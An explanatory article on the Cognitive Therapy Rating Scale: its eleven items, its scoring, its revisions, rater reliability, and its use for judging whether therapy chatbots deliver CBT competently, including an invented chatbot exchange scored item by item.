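# The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale as a test of whether a chatbot delivers CBT competently

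## What is the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, and why apply it to chatbots?

The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS) is a form for judging how well a therapist conducted one session of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). CBT is a structured treatment, often used for depression and anxiety, that helps patients test and change unhelpful thoughts and behaviours. A trained rater watches, hears or reads the session and scores eleven competencies, called items, from 0 to 6. The psychologist Jeffrey Young and Aaron Beck, the psychiatrist who founded cognitive therapy, wrote the scale for human therapists, but researchers now also use it to score chatbots.

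### What happens in CBT

The *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual*, Young and Beck's (1980) instructions for raters, describes a patient who says that bowling has become impossible. The patient feels an urge to run away on every visit to the alley but cannot say why. As an experiment, the therapist suggests that the patient close their eyes, imagine walking in, and describe what happens. The patient describes collecting a score sheet, feels the urge to get out, and then notices the thought behind it, that everyone will laugh at how badly the patient plays.

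CBT treats an episode like this as a chain of situation, thought, emotion and behaviour. The situation is the bowling alley. The expectation of laughter is an automatic thought, a quick, unexamined thought that accompanies distress. Young and Beck do not name the emotion, though fear or embarrassment is a fair guess. The behaviour is leaving, or not going at all, so the patient never finds out whether anyone would have laughed.

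An automatic thought usually rests on an assumption, a general rule that produces similar thoughts in many situations. Young and Beck do not identify this patient's assumption, but one of the typical ones they list would fit: to be happy, a person has to succeed at everything they undertake. Someone who lives by that rule would have reason to dread bowling, and probably exams too. Patients can often report their automatic thoughts, but most people are unaware of their assumptions. The therapist therefore collects thoughts from several situations and asks the patient what rule connects them.

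After identifying a thought, the patient has to treat it as a hypothesis and test it. In another of Young and Beck's examples, a patient insists that they can no longer concentrate on anything. The therapist produces a newspaper and asks how far the patient expects to get in an article about a basketball game. The patient predicts one paragraph, writes that down, and then reads all eight. Young and Beck stress that the therapist stayed neutral about the prediction beforehand, because sometimes the patient turns out to be right.

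A CBT session follows a fairly fixed order. It lasts 40 to 60 minutes, according to the checklist in *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale-Revised Scoring Rubric* (Miller, 2022). The therapist checks the patient's mood, asks about the days since they last met and reviews the homework. They then set an agenda, which Young and Beck say should take about five minutes to agree on and include no more than one or two problems. They spend most of the session on those problems, using techniques like the newspaper experiment. Towards the end they sum up, the therapist asks how the patient found the session, and they agree on new homework, such as keeping a written record of upsetting thoughts.

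### Adherence and competence

A therapist can do everything on that checklist and still do it badly. *The Structure of Competence* (Goldberg, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020), a study of the CTRS, sets out the terms researchers use for this distinction. Adherence is whether the therapist delivered the components the treatment prescribes. Competence is how skilfully the therapist delivered them and fitted them to the patient. Fidelity is adherence and competence together.

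Young and Beck give a good example of adherence without competence. A student complains that they can no longer do anything right in school. The therapist says this is understandable because depressed people have a hard time studying. The student disagrees and says they are just stupid. The therapist points out that the student did very well until a year ago, when the student's father died. The student replies that the work was easier then. The therapist says the student must be doing something right and is probably exaggerating.

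This therapist attributed a failing to depression instead of stupidity, produced evidence against a negative thought, and questioned an overstatement, all of which are standard CBT techniques. But the therapist did all the thinking, and the student spent the conversation defending the belief that CBT was supposed to weaken. Young and Beck compare this style to a high-pressure salesman's. They prefer guided discovery, in which the therapist asks questions to help patients reach their own conclusions, because patients adopt new perspectives more readily that way.

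A therapist who argues may not be adhering to CBT at all, since CBT prescribes guided discovery. The border between adherence and competence therefore depends on how precisely a manual specifies the treatment. Some studies do measure the two separately. In *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*, raters gave adherence a single score, without judging how well the therapist used the techniques, and rated competence on sixteen other items.

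The CTRS does not separate whether a therapist does something from how well the therapist does it. On eight of its eleven items, a 0 means that the therapist did not do, or did not try to do, what the item describes, and higher scores mean that the therapist did it increasingly well. A low total can therefore result from leaving out parts of CBT or from doing them clumsily, and you cannot tell which from the total alone.

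### Where the scale came from

Anyone who runs a trial of CBT needs to know that the therapists delivered CBT, which *The quality of research exploring in session measures of CBT competence* gives as the basic reason for having such measures. The CTRS was first used on a large scale in such a trial, the US National Institute of Mental Health's Treatment of Depression Collaborative Research Program, which published its main results in 1989. Most of the limited early data on the scale came from that programme. Goldberg and colleagues point out that one of the founding studies used 90 recorded sessions by nine therapists.

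The scale later spread from trials to training. Goldberg and colleagues analyzed scores for 1,264 sessions by 413 therapists in the Beck Community Initiative, which teaches CBT in a large publicly funded mental health system. The average total score rose from about 20 out of 66 before training to about 39 at the six-month follow-up. Clinicians in the initiative counted as successfully trained only if they scored at least 40 on a recorded session with one of their own clients, according to *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*.

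Certification works in a similar way. As the final step towards a certificate, the Beck Institute, the training centre that Beck founded with his daughter Judith, requires a written case and a recording of a live session with the same client (*Work Sample Guide for Certification*, 2022). A published review found more than 60 measures of CBT fidelity, of which the CTRS was the most widely used.

### The form itself

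The current version of the form, the Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale*, has two parts. Part I covers general therapeutic skills and has six items: Agenda, Feedback, Understanding, Interpersonal Effectiveness, Collaboration, and Pacing and Efficient Use of Time. Part II covers conceptualisation, strategy and technique. Its five items are Guided Discovery, Focusing on Key Cognitions or Behaviors (the choice of target), Strategy for Change (the plan), Application of Cognitive-Behavioral Techniques (how skilfully the therapist carries out the plan), and Homework. Each item has written descriptions for scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6, and raters use the odd numbers for performances in between. If the descriptions do not fit a session, raters can use a general scale from 0 ("poor") to 6 ("excellent").

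The rater adds up the item scores, with up to 36 points for Part I and 30 for Part II, for a maximum of 66. By convention, a total of 40 is the minimum for competent CBT. That is an average of just over 3.6 per item, between "satisfactory" and "good". Since only the total counts, a therapist can do very poorly on one item and still pass.

An older copy of the form, *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale* (Young and Beck, 1980), has tick boxes for the material the rater worked from: videotape, audiotape, live observation or transcript. The form therefore allowed for rating from text alone, which is all a text-only chatbot provides.

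Sources disagree about how many items the scale had at first, though this does not affect how chatbots are scored. James, Blackburn and Reichelt (2001), in *Manual of the Revised Cognitive Therapy Scale*, count thirteen items in the 1980 version and eleven in a 1988 version. Goldberg and colleagues cite the 1980 scale as having eleven, and the surviving manual with a 1980 copyright line also has eleven. However, that manual is labeled "Revised Draft", and it refers to the item on key cognitions as Section 9, although it is item 8 on the form. The mismatch could be a leftover from a longer version or a slip.

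### Three scales with nearly the same name

Two revisions of the CTRS are in use, and their abbreviations are easy to confuse. The CTS-R is a British revision from 2001, and the CTRS-R is the Beck Institute's revision from 2022.

| | CTRS | CTS-R | CTRS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Young and Beck, 1980 | Newcastle, 2001 | Beck Institute, 2022 |
| Items | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| Score per item | 0 to 6 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 3 |
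| Maximum total | 66 | 72 | 33 |
| Usual pass mark | 40 (61%) | 36 (50%) | 22 (67%) |

In *Cognitive Therapy Scale – Revised* (2001), the British team of Blackburn, James and colleagues added items on emotional expression and behaviours, dropped the separate item for Understanding, and tied the scores to six levels of skill from "incompetent" to "expert". They were also more explicit than Young and Beck that a score combines adherence and skill. A 0 means non-adherence, and a 6 means adherence with very high skill.

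The Beck Institute revised the scale because supervisors using the original gave "vastly different ratings for the same therapy session", according to its *Introducing CBT Supervisors to the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale Revised*. The revised scale, the CTRS-R, breaks each item into yes/no questions, such as whether the therapist conducted a mood check.

Even researchers mix up the names. *A quantitative process evaluation of a feasibility randomised controlled trial* and *Mental healthcare in paediatric epilepsy clinics* both call the British scale the "Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale Revised". The safest check is to count the items, because a scale with twelve is the British one. The difference matters because a total of 36 is a pass on the CTS-R, a fail on the CTRS and impossible on the CTRS-R.

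### Chatbots and simulated patients

Programs that offer CBT come in two broad designs. In a scripted app, people write the messages in advance, and fixed rules select the next message based on the user's taps or keywords. A chatbot built on a large language model uses a model trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and it generates each reply from the conversation so far and its developer's instructions. Some of these chatbots are general-purpose models instructed to act as a CBT therapist. Others, such as Ash and Therabot, are products designed specifically for mental health support.

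A supervisor could in principle read a scripted app's entire script before any patient used it. Nobody can do this with a language model, because the same opening may lead to a different conversation each time. The practical alternative is to have the chatbot conduct some sessions and judge the transcripts, much as supervisors assess human trainees.

Researchers often use simulated patients for these sessions, a practice older than chatbots. In *An evaluation of the effect of an educational intervention*, an Australian trial of CBT training for social workers, three actors learned to play a 35-year-old woman who had mild depression, cared for an elderly parent and worried about money. Two reviewers then scored the videotapes on the CTRS without knowing which group each social worker was in, and used 39 instead of 40 as the threshold.

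When a chatbot is tested, a second language model, rather than an actor, usually plays the patient. It works from a written profile of the patient's core beliefs, automatic thoughts, emotions and behaviours. In *TherapyGym*, a system for scoring and training therapy chatbots, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) defend this practice on practical and ethical grounds. They argue that large-scale tests on real patients would raise problems of risk and consent, and would repeatedly expose people to models that may be poor. They also checked whether their simulated patient kept to its profile, and the correct profile ranked first among ten candidates in all 40 conversations. This suggests that the simulated patient was consistent, but it isn't evidence that a depressed person would have reacted the same way, and Huang and colleagues do not claim to reproduce every human nuance.

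### Why borrow a clinical scale?

There are easier ways to evaluate a chatbot, but they measure something other than competence in CBT. We can see this by asking how the therapist who argued with the student would score on them.

Automatic text metrics, some of which count the words that a reply shares with a reference answer, reward fluent and relevant language, and the arguing therapist was fluent. Preference tests have a judge pick the better of two replies, and many people might pick the reassuring one. Even when they don't, a developer learns little from the choice about which skill was missing. Knowledge tests ask questions about psychology or ask for a diagnosis, but a model could define guided discovery correctly and still lecture a patient instead of using it. Huang and colleagues make broadly this case against all three approaches, and they add that newer ratings of "empathy" or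 "helpfulness" are not based on clinically validated constructs.

Huang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which Therabot improved symptoms of depression and anxiety. That is important evidence, arguably more important than any rating of technique. But patients can improve for many reasons, so a fall in symptoms does not by itself show that they received CBT, let alone competent CBT.

The CTRS is meant to address this gap. The rater has to consider the whole session, and the therapist who argues would score poorly on Guided Discovery however pleasant the prose. Separate item scores show where the weaknesses are, which Young and Beck considered one of the scale's most important functions. A chatbot's scores can also be compared with existing scores from human therapists.

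Huang and colleagues call the scale the clinical gold standard and refer to constructs with "decades of scientific validation". Goldberg and colleagues, who have worked with far more human sessions, write that its psychometric properties "are not well established". A measure can become the standard because everyone uses it, so the two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. But the more cautious one comes from the group that examined the scale itself, using data only from human therapists.

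## What does each of the eleven items measure?

A CTRS rater scores eleven items separately. A 0 usually means the therapist left something out, but on Understanding, Interpersonal Effectiveness and Guided Discovery it means the therapist did harm by constantly missing the point, being hostile or lecturing, respectively. Usually, a therapist who tried but had real trouble gets a 2, solid work gets a 4, and a 6 requires work that closely fits the particular patient.

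As an example of when to use an odd number, Young and Beck say that a therapist who set a very good agenda but no priorities should get a 5. They also ask raters to allow for how difficult the patient seems, so the same conduct can score higher with a hostile patient than with an easy one.

### Agenda and Feedback

CBT is a short treatment, and general talk about the week can easily fill an hour. The therapist should therefore start by agreeing with the patient on what to work on. After briefly reviewing the week, they list possible problems, such as crying, poor concentration or a troubled marriage, and choose among them. Young and Beck suggest considering how much distress each problem causes, how likely it is to improve, and whether the patient has suicidal wishes. They want the therapist to finish the list before discussing anything on it.

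A therapist scores 2 on the agenda item for setting a vague agenda, such as by asking what the patient wants to talk about and settling for "work". For a 4, the therapist and patient must agree on specific problems, such as anxiety at work. For a 6, they must also set priorities and fit the agenda to the available time, and the therapist must follow it. In their manual for the British CTS-R, James and colleagues suggest a quick test, in which the rater tries to name at least two specific items from the agenda.

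The therapist may still change course if another problem turns out to matter more, but should discuss this with the patient first. Young and Beck warn that the patient may otherwise conclude that the original problem is hopeless. They often see novices choose a side issue over a central one, or jump to a new problem each week without solving the last.

The Feedback item measures how well the therapist finds out whether the patient understood the session and how the patient feels about it, including anything they disliked. Young and Beck observe that depressed patients often signal understanding merely to comply, so a therapist can easily make the mistake of taking a "yes" at face value. A better therapist sums up briefly from time to time, asks the patient to put the main points in their own words, and repeats back what they think the patient has told them, inviting corrections.

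On the feedback item, a therapist scores 2 for asking for some reactions, but too few to know whether the patient followed or was satisfied. A therapist who scores 4 asks enough to know both and adjusts to the answers where necessary. A therapist who scores 6 is especially good at drawing out reactions throughout the session, including nonverbal ones. James and colleagues are more specific about frequency, expecting feedback in both directions at least every ten minutes.

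### Understanding and Interpersonal Effectiveness

The CTRS has separate items for how kind a therapist is to a patient and how well the therapist understands what is bothering the patient. A therapist can be very kind and still understand little about the problem.

Understanding measures whether the therapist sees the situation as the patient does and conveys this to the patient. Young and Beck argue that treatment will probably fail otherwise, because the therapist will target thoughts that are not central for the patient. The typical mistake is to wrongly attribute to the patient the therapist's own attitudes, conventional ones or those of a favourite theory.

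The difference between a 2 and a 4 is mostly whether the therapist notices what the patient leaves unsaid. Suppose a patient describes an argument in an angry voice but never mentions anger. A therapist who can rephrase the patient's words but keeps missing signals like this one gets a 2. So does a therapist who accurately repeats a side issue but misses the main point. A therapist who generally grasps both the words and the signals gets a 4. A therapist who understands the patient thoroughly and conveys this well, through tone as well as words, gets a 6. Young and Beck add that such a therapist may be able to predict how the patient will react in a particular situation, and why.

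Interpersonal Effectiveness covers warmth, concern, confidence, genuineness and professionalism. Young and Beck think a therapist's relaxed confidence can partly offset a depressed patient's hopelessness. Confidence also makes it easier for the therapist to impose structure and to present other points of view convincingly.

A therapist who scores 2 is unlikely to harm the patient but hinders progress by seeming impatient, aloof, insincere or not quite competent. A 4 means the therapist shows satisfactory warmth and the other qualities, with no significant problems. Young and Beck concede that a 6 differs from a 4 only in degree, although for a 6 the form also requires the therapist's manner to suit this patient in this session. James and colleagues note that more warmth isn't always better, because a therapist may hold some back near the end of treatment to help the patient let go.

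CBT therapists have to question the patient's beliefs, so they are especially likely to lose points on this item by sounding disapproving or mocking toward the patient.

### Collaboration and Pacing

Young and Beck describe collaboration as the therapist and patient working as a team against the patient's distress. Patients who helped choose the goal are less likely to pursue a different one, and they have less reason to resist a therapist who isn't trying to control them. The therapist still provides structure, but has to judge when to make a suggestion and when to wait for the patient to make one.

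The therapist gets a 2 for trying to collaborate but failing either to establish rapport or to settle on a problem that the patient thinks is important. A therapist who does both gets a 4. For a 6, the therapist also gets the patient to take as active a part as possible, for example by offering choices. A common way to lose marks is to press on with a technique that the patient considers irrelevant. Explaining the reason for the technique helps, because patients take part more conscientiously when they see how it relates to their problem.

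Miller's rubric for the CTRS-R makes the Collaboration item more concrete. Under it, the rater checks whether the therapist asked for the patient's agreement when setting the agenda, choosing techniques and planning what to do between sessions. This overlaps with other items, such as Agenda, which also covers whether the therapist and patient set the agenda together. James and colleagues avoid double counting by giving credit for collaboration over the agenda only under Agenda. Young and Beck have no such rule, so a therapist who sets an agenda jointly can earn credit for it on both items.

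Pacing and Efficient Use of Time measures whether the therapist gets as much done as the patient can absorb. Some therapists go too slowly, labouring a point the patient has already grasped or collecting far more information than they need before using it. Others go too fast, changing the subject before the patient has taken in a new idea or starting to treat a problem before understanding it.

A therapist who has significant trouble with pace or structure scores a 2, as does one who sticks inflexibly to a structure. A therapist who uses the time reasonably well and keeps control of the discussion scores a 4. A 6 requires tactfully cutting short unproductive talk and moving as fast as suits the patient. The therapist therefore sometimes has to interrupt, and James and colleagues suggest polite ways to do so. They also point out that the pace and structure should change drastically if a patient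 discloses suicidal thoughts.

### Guided Discovery

Young and Beck's example of failure on this item is the therapist who argued with the student about whether the student was stupid. They call this "high pressure" approach one of the most common stylistic errors among trainees.

By comparison, in their example of a dieter, she ate some candy and says she has no self-control. The therapist asks what she bases that on, and she explains that somebody offered her candy and she couldn't refuse. The therapist asks if she eats it every day. She says it was just this once, and it turns out she had resisted buying any in the store. The therapist then asks how often she controlled herself compared with how often she gave in, and she puts the ratio at about 100 to 1. When the therapist asks whether one lapse in a hundred would mean she was weak through and through, she smiles and says she guesses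 not.

Both therapists had evidence against a harsh belief. The student's therapist recited it, while the dieter's therapist had her supply it herself, including the number that contradicted her claim.

On this item, a therapist who relies too heavily on persuasion scores a 2 if they are supportive enough that the patient does not seem to feel attacked, and otherwise can score a 0. The student kept fighting back, which points to a 0. A therapist who scores a 4 mostly helps the patient find new perspectives by looking at evidence, considering alternatives or weighing pros and cons. One who scores a 6 is especially good at helping patients draw their own conclusions, and strikes an excellent balance between questions and other approaches.

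The description includes that balance because guided discovery involves more than asking questions. Young and Beck allow a therapist to explain, confront, and even repeat a point forcefully if the patient has already accepted it. Their criterion is whether the therapist seems to be collaborating or arguing.

A therapist can also use a question to argue a point. James and colleagues write that good questions come from a spirit of inquiry, while bad ones lead the patient to a predetermined conclusion. By that standard, the last question in the conversation about candy is flawed, because the therapist could hardly have expected any answer except "no".

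Young and Beck are less strict about this. In another of their model conversations, a patient believes that they should always work up to their potential. The therapist asks what the long-range goal is, and the patient admits to never having thought about it. The therapist asks what the patient gives up by living this way, and the patient mentions relaxing and taking vacations. The therapist then asks whether living up to one's potential to enjoy oneself might be important too. The therapist introduces the new idea, but only after the patient has worked out what they lose by following the old rule. A rater therefore can't decide the score just by checking who voiced the new perspective first.

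### Finding the target, choosing a plan and carrying it out

Items 8, 9 and 10 cover three parts of the session's central work. For the patient who wanted to run away from the bowling alley, Focusing on Key Cognitions or Behaviors measures whether the therapist found the thought that everyone would laugh and recognised its importance. Strategy for Change measures the therapist's plan for dealing with that thought. Young and Beck's dialogue stops before that stage, but a sensible plan might be for the patient to predict how many people will laugh, go bowling and count. Application of Cognitive-Behavioral Techniques would then measure how well the therapist set up that experiment.

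A therapist can succeed at one stage and fail at another. For example, a therapist might find the thought about laughter and then very skillfully teach the patient to distract themselves from it. Young and Beck list distraction as a way to relieve painful feelings temporarily, but it would leave the patient's prediction untested. This therapist would deserve a high score for the target, a low one for the plan and a high one for carrying it out.

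#### Focusing on Key Cognitions or Behaviors

Young and Beck give a second version of the bowling conversation, with a worse therapist. The patient again cannot explain the urge to leave. Instead of asking the patient to imagine the scene, this therapist suggests that the patient wishes they didn't have to bowl alone. The patient says maybe, but isn't sure. The therapist then guesses that the patient keeps thinking bowling won't solve the problems in their life. Both guesses miss the patient's fear of ridicule.

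Young and Beck call guessing a patient's thoughts "clairvoyance". If the guess is wrong, the therapist pursues a thought the patient may never have had. Even if it is correct, the patient hasn't learned how to catch such thoughts at home without the therapist. Young and Beck allow a therapist to suggest thoughts when other methods have failed, but the therapist should then offer several for the patient to choose from.

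The therapist can try many other methods first, such as acting out an upsetting conversation with the patient, or noticing a sudden change of mood and asking what the patient was thinking just before it. If the patient can't identify a thought, the therapist can ask what the event meant to them. Young and Beck describe a man who cried whenever he argued with his girlfriend but could not identify any particular thought. His answers to a series of questions showed that he took any argument to mean the end of a relationship.

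A therapist who does not try to elicit specific thoughts or behaviours scores 0. One who uses suitable techniques to elicit them scores at least 2, but only 2 if they then find no focus or focus on something irrelevant.

Above that, the score depends on the rater's own analysis of the case. A therapist who focuses on a relevant thought gets a 4 if the rater believes another would have been more fruitful, and a 6 if the choice seems right. The therapist doesn't have to do anything about the thought to get a 6. Young and Beck admit that a therapist's understanding of a case is hard to judge from one session, although they consider it crucial in the long run. They tell raters to look for indirect signs, such as whether the problems, techniques and homework are consistent with one another.

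#### Strategy for Change

Young and Beck sort the many available techniques by whether they test automatic thoughts, modify assumptions or change behaviour. One of their patients kept telling himself he was a coward. He and his therapist agreed that a coward was someone who didn't defend himself when attacked, and then went through his past to see whether the label fitted. A patient who assumes he should work all the time can gradually take more leisure and compare what happens with what he predicted. If a patient has become inactive, the therapist can help plan the day hour by hour and ask the patient to rate each activity for pleasure and for accomplishment.

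Any of these techniques might suit some patient, but it is a mistake to try one after another without an overall plan. The score is 2 if the therapist selects recognised techniques but the plan is vague or seems unlikely to help. It is 4 if the plan is generally coherent and reasonably promising, and 6 if the plan is very promising and the therapist follows it consistently and uses the most appropriate techniques. The rater should be able to see why the therapist chose the techniques, and Young and Beck want a low score if the reason is unclear or faulty.

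The plan should also follow from the therapist's understanding of the problem. A therapist who picked the wrong target on item 8 will struggle to score well on item 9, even if the techniques would have suited another patient.

#### Application of Cognitive-Behavioral Techniques

For item 10, the rater considers only how skilfully the therapist used the techniques and tries to ignore whether they were appropriate. Techniques for eliciting thoughts don't count, because item 8 covers those.

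The form gives little guidance on this item. A therapist scores 2 for significant flaws, 4 for moderate skill, and 6 for great skill and resourcefulness. Young and Beck acknowledge that skilful use is extremely difficult to specify, but they offer some criteria. The therapist should speak fluently and clearly, give the exercise an introduction, a discussion and a conclusion, and notice when the patient is doing it without real involvement.

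The newspaper experiment is their model. Even after finishing the article, the patient conceded only that they could not concentrate as well as they used to. The therapist agreed that this was probably true, pointed out that the patient could still concentrate to some extent, and suggested working to improve it. A less skilled therapist might have started an argument by insisting that the experiment had proved the patient wrong.

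#### Why the patient's improvement doesn't count

Young and Beck tell raters that a therapist can get a high score on any item even if the patient has not changed. Some patients are too rigid to respond even to skilful work, and the therapist's patience and ingenuity may still deserve a high score.

The rule also helps researchers test whether patients recover better with more competent therapists. If raters gave extra marks whenever a patient seemed to improve, competence scores would correlate with improvement even if competence had no effect on recovery.

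The rule to rate the therapist's skill rather than the patient's response is hard to keep. Young and Beck themselves suggest, in their discussion of Guided Discovery, that raters can judge an intervention partly by whether it helps the patient adopt a new perspective. James and colleagues ask raters using the British scale to consider whether the therapist's questions led to change. Miller instead asks whether the therapist used the technique in a way that would probably help a motivated client to change. That wording avoids penalizing a therapist whose patient resists change, but it requires the rater to imagine how a different patient would respond.

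### Homework

According to Young and Beck, patients who cannot apply what they learn in therapy to their lives outside will make no progress. Homework lets them practise and collect evidence. The bowler, for example, can't find out in a therapist's office whether people at the alley will laugh. The assignments Young and Beck list include recording upsetting thoughts and counting them on a wrist counter.

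Typical mistakes are skipping the review of last week's homework, explaining the new assignment too briefly and choosing an unsuitable one, any of which can limit the score to a 2. Skipping the review is especially unwise because patients may decide that they needn't do the work carefully. A 4 requires a review and a standard assignment that is relevant to the session and clear enough to follow. For a 6, the therapist tailors the assignment to the patient. For example, the bowler's standard homework would be a thought record, while a tailored assignment would be to write down a prediction of what one friend will do and then go to the alley with that friend on Thursday.

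The therapist should also ask what might keep the patient from doing the homework. Miller, who calls this item Action Plan, reserves the top score for therapists who settle when, where, how often and for how long the patient will do the task, and who assess how likely the patient is to do it. In a first session there is no earlier homework to review. The descriptions don't cover this case, so the rater can use the form's general scale instead.

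### Which items do therapists find hard?

*The Factor Structure of the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale* (Affrunti and Creed, 2019) reports the average score for each item across 1,298 sessions, which 355 clinicians in the Beck Community Initiative recorded after their initial CBT training.

| Item | Average score (0 to 6) |
|---|---|
| Interpersonal Effectiveness | 3.83 |
| Collaboration | 3.14 |
| Understanding | 3.10 |
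| Pacing and Efficient Use of Time | 2.76 |
| Focusing on Key Cognitions or Behaviors | 2.59 |
| Guided Discovery | 2.54 |
| Strategy for Change | 2.39 |
| Agenda | 2.18 |
| Feedback | 2.14 |
| Application of Cognitive-Behavioral Techniques | 2.07 |
| Homework | 1.83 |

The clinicians scored highest on skills that any kind of therapist needs and lowest on homework and technique. Their scores on Agenda and Feedback were also among the lowest, even though the form lists both as general skills.

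The form's two parts don't match how scores cluster. When Affrunti and Creed grouped items whose scores rose and fell together, Understanding, Interpersonal Effectiveness and Collaboration formed one group and the other eight items formed another. In sessions with children, all eleven items formed a single group. Other researchers sort the items by content. *Assessing Causal Pathways and Targets of Implementation Variability for EBP use*, the plan for a study of how clinicians come to use CBT, puts Agenda, Pacing and Homework in a separate group for structure. The grouping doesn't change the total, but the subtotals for Part I and Part II deserve some caution.

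Of the eleven items, Interpersonal Effectiveness also had the weakest correlation with the total score, at 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match. Application of Cognitive-Behavioral Techniques had the strongest, at 0.85. A therapist's warmth is therefore a weaker guide to how the rest of the session went than any other item.

### Scoring a warm chatbot

*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a chatbot that outscored human therapists on general skills such as communicating empathy, but had difficulty identifying key beliefs and guiding users through self-discovery. The invented exchange below shows how a chatbot can be good at the general skills and bad at the other two. Its scores are only illustrative, because a real rater would score a whole session.

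A patient writes, "My manager asked me to redo a report. I've felt sick about it all day." The chatbot replies, "That sounds really painful, especially after all the work you put in. You may be telling yourself that you're bad at your job. But one request for changes doesn't mean you've failed. She probably just wants the report to be as good as it can be." The patient answers, "I suppose. It's more that my sister got me this job." The chatbot writes, "It makes sense that you'd feel extra pressure because of that. Remember that you earned your place there, and I'm sure your sister is proud of you. Does it help to look at it that way?" The patient writes, "A bit, I guess. Thanks."

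This exchange scores a 2 for Understanding. The chatbot's replies reflect what the patient explicitly wrote, that the day was painful and that the sister's involvement matters. But the patient politely corrects the chatbot with "it's more that". The patient seems worried about something involving the sister, perhaps embarrassing her or not deserving the job, and the chatbot offers reassurance without finding out what the worry is. A rater who gave some credit for the remark about extra pressure could defend a 3.

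Guided Discovery also gets a 2. The chatbot supplies every new perspective itself: the request doesn't mean failure, the manager wants a good report, the patient earned the job, the sister is proud. The patient examines no evidence and considers no alternatives. The chatbot's only question, at the end, invites the patient to agree with a conclusion it has already reached. The score is above 0 because the tone is supportive and the patient doesn't appear to feel attacked. The therapist in the conversation about living up to one's potential also introduced a new idea, but only after asking questions that made the patient think.

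On Focusing on Key Cognitions or Behaviors, the chatbot gets a 0. It names a specific thought, that the patient is bad at the job, but it guesses this instead of asking what the patient was thinking. Young and Beck warn against this kind of clairvoyance, and a therapist who does not try to elicit thoughts scores a 0 on the form. A generous rater might give a 1, because the wrong guess prompted the patient to mention the sister. A 2 requires appropriate techniques for eliciting thoughts, and the chatbot used none.

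One question would have helped with all three items. When the patient mentioned the sister, the chatbot could have asked what went through the patient's mind about her when the manager asked for changes. Suppose the patient had answered, "That she'll hear about it and regret recommending me." That is an automatic thought in the patient's own words, and the patient can test it, for instance by considering whether the manager and the sister ever discuss reports. Eliciting it would justify a score of at least 2 on Focusing, and probably more, since the thought looks central. The chatbot could have asked this question and still been just as kind, keeping its opening remark about how painful the day sounded.

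## How is a session scored, and how reliable is the score?

A CTRS rater usually reviews a recording of a whole session. Young and Beck advise raters to list good and bad points as they listen, instead of forming one overall impression. The rater must then score every item against its written descriptions, using an odd number when the session falls between two of them. If no description fits and the rater uses the general scale instead, Young and Beck ask for a note explaining why, so that they can improve the form.

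The table illustrates this for an invented session with the patient who felt an urge to run away from the bowling alley.

| Item | Rater's note | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Agreed on bowling and poor sleep, but never got to sleep | 4 |
| Feedback | Checked that the patient followed, but not how they felt about the session | 3 |
| Understanding | Noticed embarrassment the patient hadn't mentioned | 4 |
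| Interpersonal Effectiveness | Warm and relaxed, once a little brisk | 5 |
| Collaboration | Explained the imagery exercise and asked if the patient wanted to try it | 4 |
| Pacing and Efficient Use of Time | Ten minutes on the history of the bowling league | 3 |
| Guided Discovery | Mostly questions, one short lecture on depression | 4 |
| Focusing on Key Cognitions or Behaviors | Imagery brought out the thought that everyone would laugh | 5 |
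| Strategy for Change | Sensible plan to test that prediction at the alley | 4 |
| Application of Cognitive-Behavioral Techniques | Set up the test, but left the prediction vague | 3 |
| Homework | Did not review last week's homework | 2 |

The six scores in Part I add up to 23 and the five in Part II to 18, so the total is 41 and the therapist passes by one point. But some of these scores were close calls. Another rater might judge the lecture and the neglected half of the agenda more harshly and give a 3 for each. The total would then be 39, and the therapist would fail.

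### Two ways raters go wrong

Young and Beck call the halo effect the most serious problem they have observed in raters. A rater who thinks a therapist is good tends to give high scores on everything, and one who thinks the session is bad tends to give low ones. In the invented session, a rater who likes the therapist's warmth might excuse the missing homework review and give a 4 instead of a 2. Listing good and bad points makes this less likely, because the rater has the omission in writing.

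The other problem is that raters attach their own meanings to the numbers. According to Young and Beck, the harshest raters give a 1 whenever a therapist is "unsatisfactory", and the most generous give a 5 to one who "tried hard". A rater who is one point too generous on every item adds 11 points to the total, enough to turn a 30 into a 41. Young and Beck therefore tell raters to follow the written descriptions even if the resulting number contradicts their overall impression. Under the manual, they can record that impression in a separate overall rating, but the current form has no space for one.

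### Where the cut-off of 40 came from

Researchers usually credit the cut-off to the US depression trial that first used the scale widely, citing Shaw, Elkin and colleagues (1999), *Therapist competence ratings in relation to clinical outcome in cognitive therapy*. By adopting the cut-off, the Beck Community Initiative required community clinicians to meet the standard that clinical trials set for their therapists, according to *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*.

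Goldberg and colleagues use the same benchmark of 40 without explaining why it was set there. The descriptions on the form don't provide a reason for it either, because a total of 40 averages about 3.6 per item, which doesn't correspond to any of them.

The best justification for a cut-off would be evidence that patients do markedly better with therapists who score above it. Shaw and colleagues compared therapists' competence with patients' recovery and found a weaker and less consistent link than they expected. A score of 40 is a useful common standard, but this evidence doesn't establish it as the point at which CBT starts to work.

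### How raters learn to agree

The Beck Community Initiative has published unusually detailed accounts of how it trains its raters, who are all doctoral-level CBT experts. According to Affrunti and Creed, new raters receive the manual and extra scoring rules, observe experienced raters' meetings, and practise on archived recordings. To qualify, they must score five consecutive recordings within one point of a reference score on every item and agree with the reference on whether each total reaches 40.

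A rater can meet this requirement while being consistently harsh or generous. Suppose the reference scores for a recording add up to 52, and a new rater scores all eleven items one point lower. The rater's total is 41, which is 11 points too low, but the recording still counts towards the five because every item is within one point and both totals are above 40. Usually a rater will be too high on some items and too low on others, so the errors will partly cancel out.

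Raters can also change their standards over time, which researchers call drift. To prevent this, the initiative's raters meet regularly. They each score the same recording alone, then compare scores and explain their reasons. Goldberg and colleagues report that they then agree on a consensus score. The meetings probably improve agreement, but they may also teach the group habits that an equally expert rater elsewhere wouldn't have. Two raters from this programme may therefore agree more with each other than either would with an outsider.

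### What the intraclass correlation measures

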